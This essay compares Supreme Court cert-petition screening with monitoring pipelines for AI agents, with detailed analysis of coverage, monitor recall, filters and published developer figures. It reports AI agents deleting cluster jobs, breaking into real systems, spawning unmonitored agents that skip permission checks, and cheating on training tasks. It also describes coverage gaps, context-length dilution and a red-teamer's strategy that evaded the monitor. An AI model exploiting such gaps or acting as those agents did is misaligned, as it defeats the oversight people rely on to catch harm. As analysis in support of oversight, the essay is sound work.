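# Automated triage for human oversight of AI, and what Supreme Court case selection shows about its blind spots

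## How the Supreme Court screens petitions and how AI monitors screen activity

Automated triage is a way to oversee AI systems that do far more than people can check. One AI model reads the record of what another has done and flags the parts that look worrying. People then examine those parts and little else. AI developers now use automated triage on agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

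The arrangement saves a great deal of labour, but human reviewers can correct mistakes only in the cases that reach them. They will probably not know that the other cases existed.

The US Supreme Court has had a version of this problem for more than fifty years. It receives around four thousand requests for review a year and hears fewer than a hundred cases. Since 1972, law clerks, mostly recent graduates who work for a justice for about a year, have done much of the first reading for the justices collectively. Scholars have studied the results for decades, some with access to justices' private papers. AI monitoring is too new to have a comparable body of research. In both settings, "screener" can mean the clerk or software that decides what reaches the decision-maker.

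### One petition's route through the Court

A party that has lost in a federal appeals court, or in a state's highest court on a point of federal law, generally has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The request is called a petition for a writ of certiorari, or cert petition, and the Court can refuse it in nearly all cases. Petitioners who cannot afford the filing fee, many of them prisoners, file *in forma pauperis*, which waives it.

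The winner in the lower court, now the respondent, may file a brief arguing against review. The Court's *Rule 15. Briefs in Opposition; Reply Briefs; Supplemental Briefs* makes that brief optional except in death-penalty cases or when the Court orders one. Most respondents waive it, and *Briefs in Opposition to Cert Petitions*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General, reports that the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, does so at least 90 percent of the time. The Court denies most petitions without receiving a response, so the first reader usually has only one side's account of why the case matters.

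That first reader is a clerk in the cert pool, in which one clerk writes a memo on each petition for all the participating justices. *The "Bermuda Triangle?"* (Palmer, 2001), a study of the pool's influence based on the papers of two justices, dates its start to October 1972. Each participating justice's chambers (individual office) receives an equal, random share of the petitions. The assigned clerk writes a pool memo of two to twenty pages that covers, in order, the issues, the facts, the lower court's opinion, the parties' arguments, and the reasons for and against taking the case. Early memos often left open whether to take the case, but in the 1983 Term the format gained a final "Recommendation" section, usually one to three sentences long.

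The memo then goes to every chamber in the pool, currently seven of the nine, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court. In each chamber, another clerk marks up the memo for their own justice, adding analysis or disagreeing with the author. Justices Alito and Gorsuch are not in the pool and rely on their own clerks to read the petitions.

Any one justice can then put the petition on the discuss list by asking to talk about it at the next private conference. If no justice asks, the petition goes on what SCOTUSblog calls the "dead list", and the Court denies it without discussion or a vote. The denial appears in a public list of orders, normally without reasons. The dead list is private, so a losing petitioner cannot tell whether any justice asked to discuss the case.

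The justices vote on petitions in conference, without their clerks. Four of the nine votes are enough to grant review, so a minority can take up a case that the majority would rather leave alone. The Court holds about two dozen of these conferences each term. For more than a decade, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions* page, the justices have generally agreed to hear a case only after "relisting" it, which means carrying it over to at least one more conference.

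They can also ask for more information before deciding. In a call for a response, the Court asks a respondent who has not filed a brief to file one. In a call for the views of the Solicitor General, it invites the government's lawyer to advise, typically because the case could affect the federal government. The call for a response is important because a petition can look strong when only its author has described the case. Rule 15 requires the respondent's lawyers to point out any misstatement in the petition in their response brief, not later. The Court can therefore check the petitioner's account by requesting just one brief from a party that already knows the case.

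The Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) lists 3,856 filings for the 2024 Term, which opened in October 2024. Of these, 1,329 were paid and 2,527 were unpaid (*in forma pauperis*). The justices heard argument in 73 cases. *The Statistics* (2025), the Harvard Law Review's annual tally, counts the petitions the Court acted on during the term, including some left over from the previous one. By that count, the Court granted 68 of 4,021 petitions, or 1.7 percent. It granted 4.7 percent of paid petitions (64 of 1,369) and 0.2 percent of unpaid ones (4 of 2,652).

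The following term looks similar. Supreme Court Report's *Questions presented* gives an unofficial count of 1,432 paid and 2,702 unpaid petitions for the 2025 Term. By early May 2026, the justices had accepted 59 cases for argument in that term, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

Most petitions are eliminated before the justices meet to discuss them. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, estimates that the discuss list held about 125 cases in the 2022 Term, roughly 3 percent of petitions, and the Court granted 60. A petition that reached the list therefore had roughly an even chance of being granted. The list used to be much longer. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote in a book first published in 1987 that the justices would discuss fifteen to thirty of every hundred petitions on a conference list.

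### One transcript's route through a monitoring pipeline

The AI counterpart of a petition is a transcript, the log of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to repair a failing test in the company's model-training code. Over an hour, the agent edits a dozen files. It also switches off a logging tool that was slowing the test down and never switches it back on. This may be carelessness, but an agent trying to hide what it did next would also do this.

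A monitor is an AI model that reads another system's outputs or actions and flags those that look concerning. Whether anyone finds out about concerning activity depends first on coverage, the share of all activity that the monitor reads. Gaps in coverage can have mundane causes, such as which programming interface a developer uses. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers who build agents on the company's models, lists two interfaces for sending requests. The monitoring system covers one of them, and requests sent through the other get different safety checks.

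If the monitor does read the transcript and flags the disabled logging, that flag is still a weak signal. OpenAI tells developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions or that the user broke a rule. The guide also warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so it advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

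Because flags are so often wrong, a pipeline may include a filter, a later automated stage that discards some of them so that people see fewer false alarms. In the invented case, a filter might drop the flag on the grounds that engineers often switch off that logging tool. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that cases the monitor has caught can be lost at this stage. Anthropic's published figures on its own pipeline do not cover this stage.

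If the flag survives, the case escalates, meaning it passes to a human reviewer. It may arrive as a summary, leaving the reviewer to click through to the full transcript or search for it. OpenAI's alerts to developers are an extreme example, since they carry at most a description of the category of concern, and the developer has to use identification numbers to find the work in question. The case waits in a review queue until somebody opens it. The reviewer then judges whether the behaviour is really concerning and decides what to do, such as closing the case, questioning the engineer who set the task, or investigating the agent. Everything that the monitor or the filter processed but did not escalate makes up the discards.

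The timing of a monitor's review matters as much as its accuracy. GovAI examined "offline" monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after they happen. It can uncover sabotage and help people repair the damage, but it cannot prevent anything in the transcript under review. Real-time blocking holds an action until a monitor or a person approves it, so the agent has to wait. OpenAI's system for developers falls between the two. It reviews activity while the agent keeps working and can halt a conversation, but a harmful action may already be complete by then, and halting does not reverse it. In the invented case, offline review might find the next morning that logging had been disabled, while a real-time block would have stopped the command that disabled it.

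### Recall, false positives and base rates

A hypothetical example shows how to measure such a pipeline. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 are truly concerning. The base rate, meaning the share of all transcripts that are truly concerning, is then 0.1 percent.

The monitor flags 8 of the 10 concerning transcripts, so its recall, the share of truly concerning cases that a stage passes on, is 80 percent. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless transcripts, which adds about 100 false positives. Only 8 of the roughly 108 flags, or about one in fourteen, are real problems. Most flags are wrong even though the monitor correctly classifies 99 percent of harmless transcripts, because harmless transcripts far outnumber concerning ones. If only one of the 10,000 transcripts were concerning, fewer than one in a hundred of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

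Now add a filter that removes 80 of the 100 false positives and, by mistake, 2 of the 8 real cases. The queue shrinks to 26 transcripts, and 6 of them are real. Reviewers will notice the improvement, since nearly one case in four now deserves their time. They will not notice the two real cases that the filter threw away. If they then recognise 5 of the 6 as concerning and close the last one by mistake, the pipeline as a whole has caught 5 out of 10. That figure is its end-to-end recall: the share of truly concerning cases that a human both sees and recognises. The same number comes from multiplying the recall of each stage:

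0.80 × 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50

None of the three stages looks terrible on its own. The result also covers only the transcripts the monitor read. If the agents produced another 10,000 transcripts that the monitor didn't read, containing 10 more concerning cases, end-to-end recall falls to 25 percent.

In practice, nobody knows that there were 10 concerning cases to begin with. Developers therefore use seeded test cases, which are concerning transcripts they construct themselves, and check whether the monitor flags them. GovAI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, but cautions that the results are informative only if the constructed cases resemble what a misaligned AI would do.

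### Where the two systems match and where they part

| | Supreme Court | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The case | Cert petition | Transcript of an agent's activity |
| First reader | One clerk, chosen at random | Monitor |
| What the first reader produces | Pool memo on every petition | Flag on a small share of transcripts |
| Second look | Mark-up by a clerk in each chamber | Filter that can discard the flag |
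| What the decision-maker takes up | Discuss list | Review queue |
| Ways to learn more | Call for a response; views of the Solicitor General | Opening the full transcript; asking whoever set the task |
| Decision | Four votes of nine | Reviewer's judgment and response |
| Discards | Petitions denied without discussion | Transcripts never flagged, or flagged and then filtered out |

Some rows match more closely than others. A pool clerk who thinks a petition worthless still writes a memo about it. That memo goes to seven chambers, where another clerk can object, and any justice can still put the case forward. A monitor that finds nothing wrong with a transcript sends the reviewers nothing. The second stage of screening also differs, because clerks who mark up a memo can change a justice's mind about a petition but cannot remove it, while a filter is meant to remove items. The Court's screeners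 therefore have less formal power over what gets through than an AI pipeline's do. In practice they may have more power than this suggests, since a justice with thousands of petitions to decide may follow the recommendation without looking further.

Three further differences, in the purpose of the screening and in the cases themselves, limit how far lessons from one system apply to the other.

The Court does not take cases simply because a lower court got them wrong. Mayer Brown's *Opposing Certiorari in the US Supreme Court* (1999), a law firm's guide for lawyers, says the correctness of the lower court's judgment is of some importance but "rarely controlling". A petitioner has to show something more, such as disagreement among the appeals courts or a federal question with large practical consequences. The justices can therefore do their job properly and still leave an error standing. An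 AI reviewer, however, is looking for the errors themselves. If an agent sabotaged an experiment, the pipeline should report it to a person whether or not it raises an interesting general question.

This also affects measurement. Whether the agent disabled the logging to hide something is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, so it makes sense to measure what share of such cases the monitor caught. But whether a petition deserved review depends largely on what the justices wanted to spend their time on. The 1.7 percent grant rate reflects their choices, and treating it as the base rate of worthy petitions would assume that the screening worked.

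Every cert petition comes from someone who wants the Court to hear the case, so the clerk starts with an argument for review and looks for its weaknesses. An AI monitor reads a transcript that contains no such argument and has to find the one troubling command among hundreds of ordinary ones. If the agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, it may have made that command look routine. This kind of concealment has no close parallel in petitions, because petitioners are trying to be noticed.

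The contrast is not absolute. Many unpaid petitions come from prisoners, who often write without a lawyer and may not be effective advocates for themselves. That could explain why unpaid petitions rarely succeed, but the low success rate fits equally well with Palmer's remark that most petitions are frivolous, especially prisoners' unpaid ones. Some AI incidents also get an advocate. GovAI mentions that OpenAI's employees flag some transcripts independently of the monitor. But an employee has to notice something first, and GovAI worries that employees may catch only the obvious cases.

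When the Court turns down a petition, the same legal question usually comes back, because other people litigate it in other courts and one of them eventually files a petition. Clerks count on this. In a 1970s memo that Palmer quotes, about a dispute that mattered to medical publishers and research libraries, the clerk called the case important but close and suggested that the Court might wait for further developments, since it was the first of its kind under the statute. The justices took it anyway. Waiting can also improve the eventual decision, because more judges will have written about the problem by then.

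Unlike a legal question, a missed AI incident may not come up again. An agent that has copied a password or quietly corrupted a set of test results may have no need to repeat the act, and the evidence can get harder to find as other work accumulates. That is one reason GovAI wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. Here too the difference is one of degree. A rare act with lasting effects gives no second chance to catch it, but developers run many copies of the same model, so a bad behavior that the monitor misses once may well appear again, much as a legal question does.

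The Court also has losses of that kind, if one considers people rather than legal questions. In 2007 Justice Thomas described the petition of Ryan Heath Dickson, a death-row prisoner, which the clerk's office had refused because it arrived a day late. Texas executed Dickson without any justice having seen the petition.

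## Mapping the pipeline and counting what each stage removes

The clerk's office refused Dickson's petition, so it never reached the cert pool, and nobody studying the pool memos could have counted it as a loss. AI monitoring can also lose cases before the monitor has read anything. A map of the pipeline therefore has to start with everything the agents do, including work that no monitor reads, and follow it until a person recognises a problem.

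### Drawing the funnel

A developer can map its pipeline as a funnel. At the top, it lists every route by which people or programs use its models, including the coding tool its engineers work in, scripts that call a model directly, automated tests, training runs, and the work of outside contractors. Next to each route, it writes which monitor covers it, if any, and how much of the traffic that monitor reads. The later stages go underneath, with the number of items that enter and leave each one in an ordinary week. The map should also show where activity can escape review because an employee opted out of monitoring, a setting turned off the logs, or a flag sat in the queue until somebody cleared it unread.

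Counts can mislead when stages use different units. For example, a monitor may check single actions while a researcher reads whole transcripts. If 10,000 flags come from 2,000 transcripts and the researcher opens 20 of those transcripts, the researcher has looked at 1 in 100. Dividing 20 transcripts by 10,000 flags would wrongly give 1 in 500.

Weekly counts are easy to collect, but they measure only volume. A filter that discards 95 percent of flags may remove no real problems or nearly all of them, and the counts would look the same. To tell which, the developer also needs to estimate each stage's recall, for example with seeded test cases.

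### Multiplying the stages

The calculation in the previous section had three stages. A fuller version has five:

end-to-end recall = coverage × monitor recall × filter pass rate × chance of being opened × chance of being recognised

Each rate after the first is conditional, applying only to the concerning cases that survived the previous stage. The filter pass rate, for example, is the share of correctly flagged cases that the filter lets through. Developers can measure what share of all activity the monitor reads, but coverage in the formula is the share of *concerning* activity it reads. The two shares are equal only if concerning activity is as common in what the monitor doesn't read as in what it does.

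In an invented example, a monitor reads 60 percent of activity and flags 91 percent of the concerning cases in it. The filter passes 70 percent of those flagged cases, people open half of what it passes, and they recognise 90 percent of the concerning cases they open. The table follows 1,000 concerning cases through the pipeline.

| Stage | Rate | Concerning cases left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
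| Monitor reads the case | 0.60 | 600 | 400 |
| Monitor flags it | 0.91 | 546 | 54 |
| Filter passes it | 0.70 | 382 | 164 |
| A person opens it | 0.50 | 191 | 191 |
| The person recognises it | 0.90 | 172 | 19 |

End-to-end recall is about 17 percent, even though the monitor's own recall is 91 percent. A perfect monitor would raise end-to-end recall to only 19 percent, whereas opening every case that passes the filter would double it to 34 percent.

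Multiplying the rates is exact only if each one is measured on the cases that passed the earlier stages, and teams that test their stages separately will often get this wrong. Suppose half of all concerning transcripts are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags every blatant one and 40 percent of the subtle ones, so its recall is 70 percent. The filter passes 90 percent of the blatant cases it receives and 20 percent of the subtle ones. A team that tests the filter on an even mixture will measure a pass rate of 55 percent and multiply 0.70 by 0.55 to get about 39 percent. The true figure is 49 percent, because most of the cases that reach the filter are blatant. Sending the same seeded cases through the whole pipeline avoids this mistake. It also lets the team report the two kinds of case separately, which matters more because this pipeline passes on 90 percent of blatant cases and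 only 8 percent of subtle ones.

A recall of 17 percent can be less serious if the behaviour recurs. If a model does the same harmful thing ten times, and each act has an independent 17 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that people discover at least one is about 85 percent. But the chances may not be independent. If all ten acts happen on a route that no monitor reads, the chance of discovery is zero.

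### Anthropic's pipeline in February 2026

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives figures for several of these stages in the monitoring of Claude Code, the coding agent through which the company's models most often take consequential actions internally. For more than 90 percent of employees, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least 10 percent of the agent's code edits and commands. A fairly small minority have opted out, some because they handle user data that needs privacy protections the monitor cannot yet provide.

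Coverage is higher than 10 percent because each check examines the whole sequence of actions so far, not only the latest one. Earlier actions are therefore more likely to be examined. If each action independently has a 10 percent chance of triggering a check, an action with nineteen more after it has an 88 percent chance of being examined at least once, while the last action of a session has a 10 percent chance. If an agent switched off a logging tool early in a long task, the monitor would probably examine that action, but it would probably miss the same action in the agent's final command.

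The monitor produces about 10,000 positives a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removes common kinds of false alarm. The same model summarises what is left recursively, which means that it also summarises its own summaries. A researcher reads the results along with about 20 full transcripts a week. That is one full transcript for every 500 positives, although several positives may come from the same transcript. Anthropic does not give the number of flags that survive the filter or the number of summaries the researcher reads. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the filter or the researcher's limited time removes more. (What a summary leaves out is a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

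Anthropic tested the monitor on four sets of transcripts, all containing constructed or edited misbehaviour:

| Test transcripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks, with tool results written by a model | 187 | 91% |
| Simple model-written attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Other attacks, supplied by research trainees working with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
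| Real transcripts that staff edited by hand to add an attack | 5 | 100% |

The last set is the most realistic because it starts from real work chosen for the good opportunities it offered for harm. But it has only five attacks, and a monitor that caught only 55 percent of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in twenty. The people who edited the transcripts also did not revise their attacks in response to what the monitor caught, though a determined adversary might.

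All four results describe the monitor alone. Anthropic states that it did not evaluate the filter, so the rate for the next stage, by which the 91 percent must be multiplied, is unknown. Anthropic also reports that neither its monitors nor its employees found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it worries about. This is somewhat reassuring about blatant sabotage, but much less so about subtle sabotage, because little is known about the stages between the monitor and the researcher.

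The February report contains no recognition rate either, because Anthropic did not evaluate how well its staff investigate odd behaviour once they find it. Anthropic expects them to catch blatant misalignment but says they may miss subtler kinds "where there isn't a smoking gun".

Two other observations suggest that the 0.9 in the invented example may be too high. First, Claude Code usually asks its user to approve unfamiliar commands before it runs them, and Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic attributes this to nearly every command being harmless, which gives users little reason for caution. Second, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post Anthropic published at the end of August, reports that automated monitors had flagged some of the company's training tasks as flawed, for instance because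 a model could cheat on them. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewing training tasks differs from reviewing agents' transcripts, but both require a person who has seen many false alarms to recognise a real one.

### A first test of the filter

Anthropic's April 2026 update on the risks of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, supplied some of the missing figures. The filtering stage now discarded 95 percent of the flags from the main monitor. A summarising tool sent about 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher, and across the whole pipeline researchers read around 50 transcripts a week.

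To test the second stage, staff took five transcripts of attacks that people had simulated in an internal exercise and mixed them into a day of ordinary traffic. Four of the five remained after filtering. This is the right kind of test because it measures what survives the filter, not just what the monitor flags. But with only five cases, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic did not run such a test on its other monitor's filter. It also changes its filters regularly without measuring how each change affects recall, so the results of even a large test could soon be out of date.

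Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs running on Anthropic's computing clusters. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of sabotage and an accidental deletion did not look like one. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see both incidents. The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions the model took, and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had found by other means.

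The April update also shows how much a monitor's recall depends on the test. On one set of difficult cases, the monitor flagged 87 percent. When staff put 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of harmless activity before each case, it flagged 63 percent. When they added another 200,000 tokens after it as well, it flagged 32 percent. Anthropic notes that the last condition is less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times during a transcript. Even so, the drop makes February's coverage figure less reassuring, because a check late in a long session counts as covering an early action but may well miss it.

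Deliberate evasion did more damage. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the pipeline, and the monitor caught almost none of the transcripts that used the attacker's best strategy. Reporting only an average over all attacks would hide this result.

### Sampling rates by type of traffic

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, describes the pipeline as it stood in mid-July. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a condensed version of that description, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, tabulates its rates. One monitor reads only what the model writes, and a second also reads the prompt (the instructions and material the model was responding to). A "scaffold" is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

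| Type of internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other output with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool use in common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
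| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. Because it receives earlier steps along with the sampled one, it reads roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds, according to the security blog.

Coverage varies too much for a single figure to describe it. Traffic in the top row gets a complete first reading, while a route in the fourth row gets almost none. If the monitor samples requests independently at 0.2 percent, it has about a one in three chance of reading at least one request in a session of 200. Some uses other than coding get no offline monitoring. Mowshowitz adds that the monitors skip steps in which the model uses no tool, on the theory that such steps cannot do harm. He objects that a model could use them to plan, or to talk a user into something. He would prefer that every kind of traffic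 have some chance of being read.

Anthropic defends uneven coverage by arguing that it works like a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall. This holds only if a misaligned model neither knows where the gaps are nor aims for them. In the April update, Anthropic conceded that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them competently, partly because the model did not mention them when asked to guess the pipeline's main weaknesses. That evidence depends on the model's candour, since a model that meant to exploit a gap would have a reason not to mention it.

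From the August figures, Mowshowitz calculates that the filter, the second stage, cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, and finds that in two cases it also lost most of the true positives. At that rate, 10,000 false alarms would shrink to 54, which a small team can read in a week. Mowshowitz thinks the losses are tolerable if the filter drops real cases more or less at random, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still get caught. But he worries that the losses follow a pattern. The two deletions in the spring suggest that some do, since the filter apparently dropped both for the same reason.

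By 31 August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents, so the table is probably out of date for some of the thinly sampled routes.

### Activity that never enters the queue

The extension followed a summer in which Anthropic found several problems outside its monitoring. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a testing environment run by an outside company was unintentionally connected to the internet. Anthropic said its security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had mostly just run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

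Once such a gap comes to light, the next step is to establish how much activity the search for other incidents covered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to ask which models, period and types of test those runs included, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case, in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and weren't monitored either. People noticed only because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs, and they might not have noticed if it had quietly copied something instead. Anthropic believes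 the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

The largest gap concerned the risk that people would misuse a model. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated would-be attackers.

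A single setting, meant only for internal use, caused the whole gap. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. This left the queue empty, as it would also have been if the contractors had behaved well, so the logs could not reveal the blocking failure as an engineer might reasonably have expected. In the formula, coverage was zero, so end-to-end recall was zero however good the classifiers were. Anthropic wrote its February risk report while the gap was still open, and it now acknowledges that it did not consider these platforms a source of risk at all.

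Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could go back and look. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent during the period. The search forms a small funnel of its own:

- The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. That left 440.
- Of the 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw forbidden answers out of a model in order to test it.
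- Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

The search found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, in part because most conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained work. This argument is fair and does not depend on the search having caught everything.

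The search is less conclusive than the figure of 62 suggests. The Next Web's article gives no recall for the model that did the flagging. The sorting that followed also removed red-teaming transcripts, where a bad actor would have been hardest to spot because legitimate red-teamers also ask how to make pathogens more dangerous. In a footnote to its report, Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a bad actor could probably have found a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. By subtraction, there were 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, and staff read 30 of them. If one in ten of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about 4 percent of the time. The sample therefore makes widespread abuse unlikely but could easily have missed one or two people. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely.

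The Supreme Court's closest equivalent to a separate, less closely watched stream is the docket of petitions from people who cannot pay. The Court numbers these petitions separately, so their outcomes are easy to track. It granted 4 of them in the 2024 Term, but would have granted about 124 at the rate for paid petitions. The Court's overall grant rate hides this thirtyfold difference, much as an average coverage figure would hide the difference between the rows of Anthropic's table.

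But the unpaid petitions do enter the queue, and each gets its pool memo, so coverage is complete, which it was not for the contractors. If worthy unpaid petitions get lost, it happens later, when a clerk or a justice fails to see their merit. The low grant rate cannot show whether that happens, because weak petitions would also produce a low rate. A developer who finds no incidents in a 0.2 percent sample of its traffic faces the same ambiguity, and nobody has read the other 99.8 percent.

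### What developers publish

GovAI complains that outsiders cannot work out end-to-end recall from public reporting. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. It faults Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are seeded test cases, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI's main evidence is that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, but GovAI doubts that this means much. For example, the monitor in the invented pipeline with blatant and subtle cases misses 60 percent of the subtle ones, but it would score perfectly on OpenAI's measure if employees reported only blatant ones.

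GovAI recommends that companies report four figures, and its fifth recommendation concerns the quality of the test cases behind them. The table lists all five recommendations alongside the formula and Anthropic's disclosures.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it would tell outsiders | What Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of model output monitored, by type of deployment | Coverage | Sampling rates by type of traffic (August) |
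| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Monitor recall × filter pass rate | Four of five in one small test (April) |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Chance of being recognised | No test of follow-up investigations (February) |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | How long damage can continue | No figure in February's monitoring appendix |
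| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Whether the second and third figures mean anything | Five edited real transcripts (February); attacks by a METR staff member (April) |

The criticism of Anthropic applies fully to the February report but less to the later ones, because the April test put seeded cases through the filter and the August rates nearly satisfy the first recommendation. Recognition is still the stage with the least information.

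GovAI's second and third recommendations could also miss one factor in the formula, the share of cases sent to human review that a person opens. If a company counts every case in the queue as "sent" and measures escalation only among the cases that people read, the loss of unread cases appears in neither figure. In the invented example, that would hide the loss of 191 cases out of 1,000, more than the monitor and its reviewers together lose through misjudgment. Companies should therefore report this share too.

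Full disclosure has a drawback that GovAI's summary does not discuss. Outsiders can use a table of sampling rates to judge how much to trust the monitoring, but a future model could also learn from it where monitoring is thin, because models learn from public text. For that reason, Anthropic left its pipeline's most serious weaknesses out of the public version of its April update. One alternative is to show the details to an independent examiner, and the METR exercise was a step in that direction. The exercise turned up several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz at first took that as good news, then reconsidered because it meant the company had been running the pipeline with worse weaknesses than those a skilled attacker found in three weeks.

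## Choosing the criteria for escalation

The filter that dropped the two accidental deletions from Anthropic's queue was probably working as intended, since its purpose was to look for dangerous sabotage. Making it better at recognising sabotage would not have helped. Someone would have had to change its criteria, the features of a case that determine whether the case goes to a person.

A screener with little time for each case relies on cues, features that are quick to spot and usually accompany a case worth examining. Cues fail when a case is important for a reason nobody thought to look for. The Supreme Court is useful for studying this because it publishes its criteria, and the clerks' memos show which ones the clerks act on.

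### Rule 10 and cue theory

The Court's written criteria are in its Rule 10, which Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 10* reproduces. Review is a matter of "judicial discretion", and the Court grants it only for "compelling reasons". The rule's first example is a federal appeals court that has contradicted another appeals court on the same important matter. Lawyers call this a circuit split, and while it lasts, the same federal law means different things in different parts of the country.

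The examples do not bind the justices and are, in the rule's words, "neither controlling nor fully measuring the Court's discretion". According to the law firm Mayer Brown, most successful petitions fit one of three patterns: a split among federal circuits or state supreme courts, a lower-court decision that conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, or an important question of federal law with large practical consequences. The firm describes the selection as "a patterned kind of intuition". A clerk can often check for a split by comparing two opinions, but has to predict whether a question will have large consequences.

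In 1963 the political scientist Joseph Tanenhaus and his colleagues proposed cue theory to explain how the justices coped with the volume of petitions. They argued that justices cannot study every petition closely, so they look for a few visible features and give serious attention only to petitions that have at least one. Watson (2004), in a dissertation on petitions from people who cannot pay court fees, lists features that earlier studies had linked to success, including a reference to a conflict between courts, a claim that the legal issue is new or important, a dissent in the court below, and a reversal earlier in the case.

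Cue theory works better in some courts than in others. Flango's *Case Selection in the Georgia and Illinois Supreme Courts* tested three theories and found cue theory the least useful. Cue theory also describes justices reading petitions, but under the cert pool the first reader is usually a clerk. Finding out which cues matter at that stage requires looking at the clerks' memos.

### What predicts a clerk's recommendation

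In *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, Blake, Hacker and Hopwood (2015) used Justice Blackmun's papers to study a random sample of paid petitions from the 1987 to 1993 Terms, recording the features of each case and the pool clerk's recommendation. They mainly wanted to know whether new clerks recommend fewer grants over the summer, which the next section discusses, but their model also estimates how much each cue counts. The model covers 620 petitions from federal appeals courts and treats any recommendation other than denial as positive, including advice to call for a response or to ask for the Solicitor General's views.

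The model is a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of a positive recommendation when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a feature's coefficient gives its odds ratio, the number by which the feature multiplies the odds. The coefficient for a circuit split is 3.304, so its odds ratio is about 27. Four case features had a statistically significant effect. The ranges in the last column follow from the study's standard errors.

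| Feature of the case | Coefficient | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alleges a circuit split | 3.304 | 27 | 8 to 96 |
| Clerk alleges that the lower court altered precedent | 2.162 | 8.7 | 3.5 to 21 |
| An outside group filed a supporting or opposing brief | 1.675 | 5.3 | 1.8 to 16 |
| The federal government is the petitioner | 1.391 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 16 |

A split multiplies the odds of a positive recommendation by 27, but it raises the probability by a smaller factor. The estimated probability is about 1.2 percent for a petition with none of the features in the model, about 25 percent with a split alone, and about 64 percent with a split and an outside brief. The ranges are wide, so the order of the cues is more reliable than their exact size. The result for the government is the least reliable, since it loses statistical significance in two other versions of the model.

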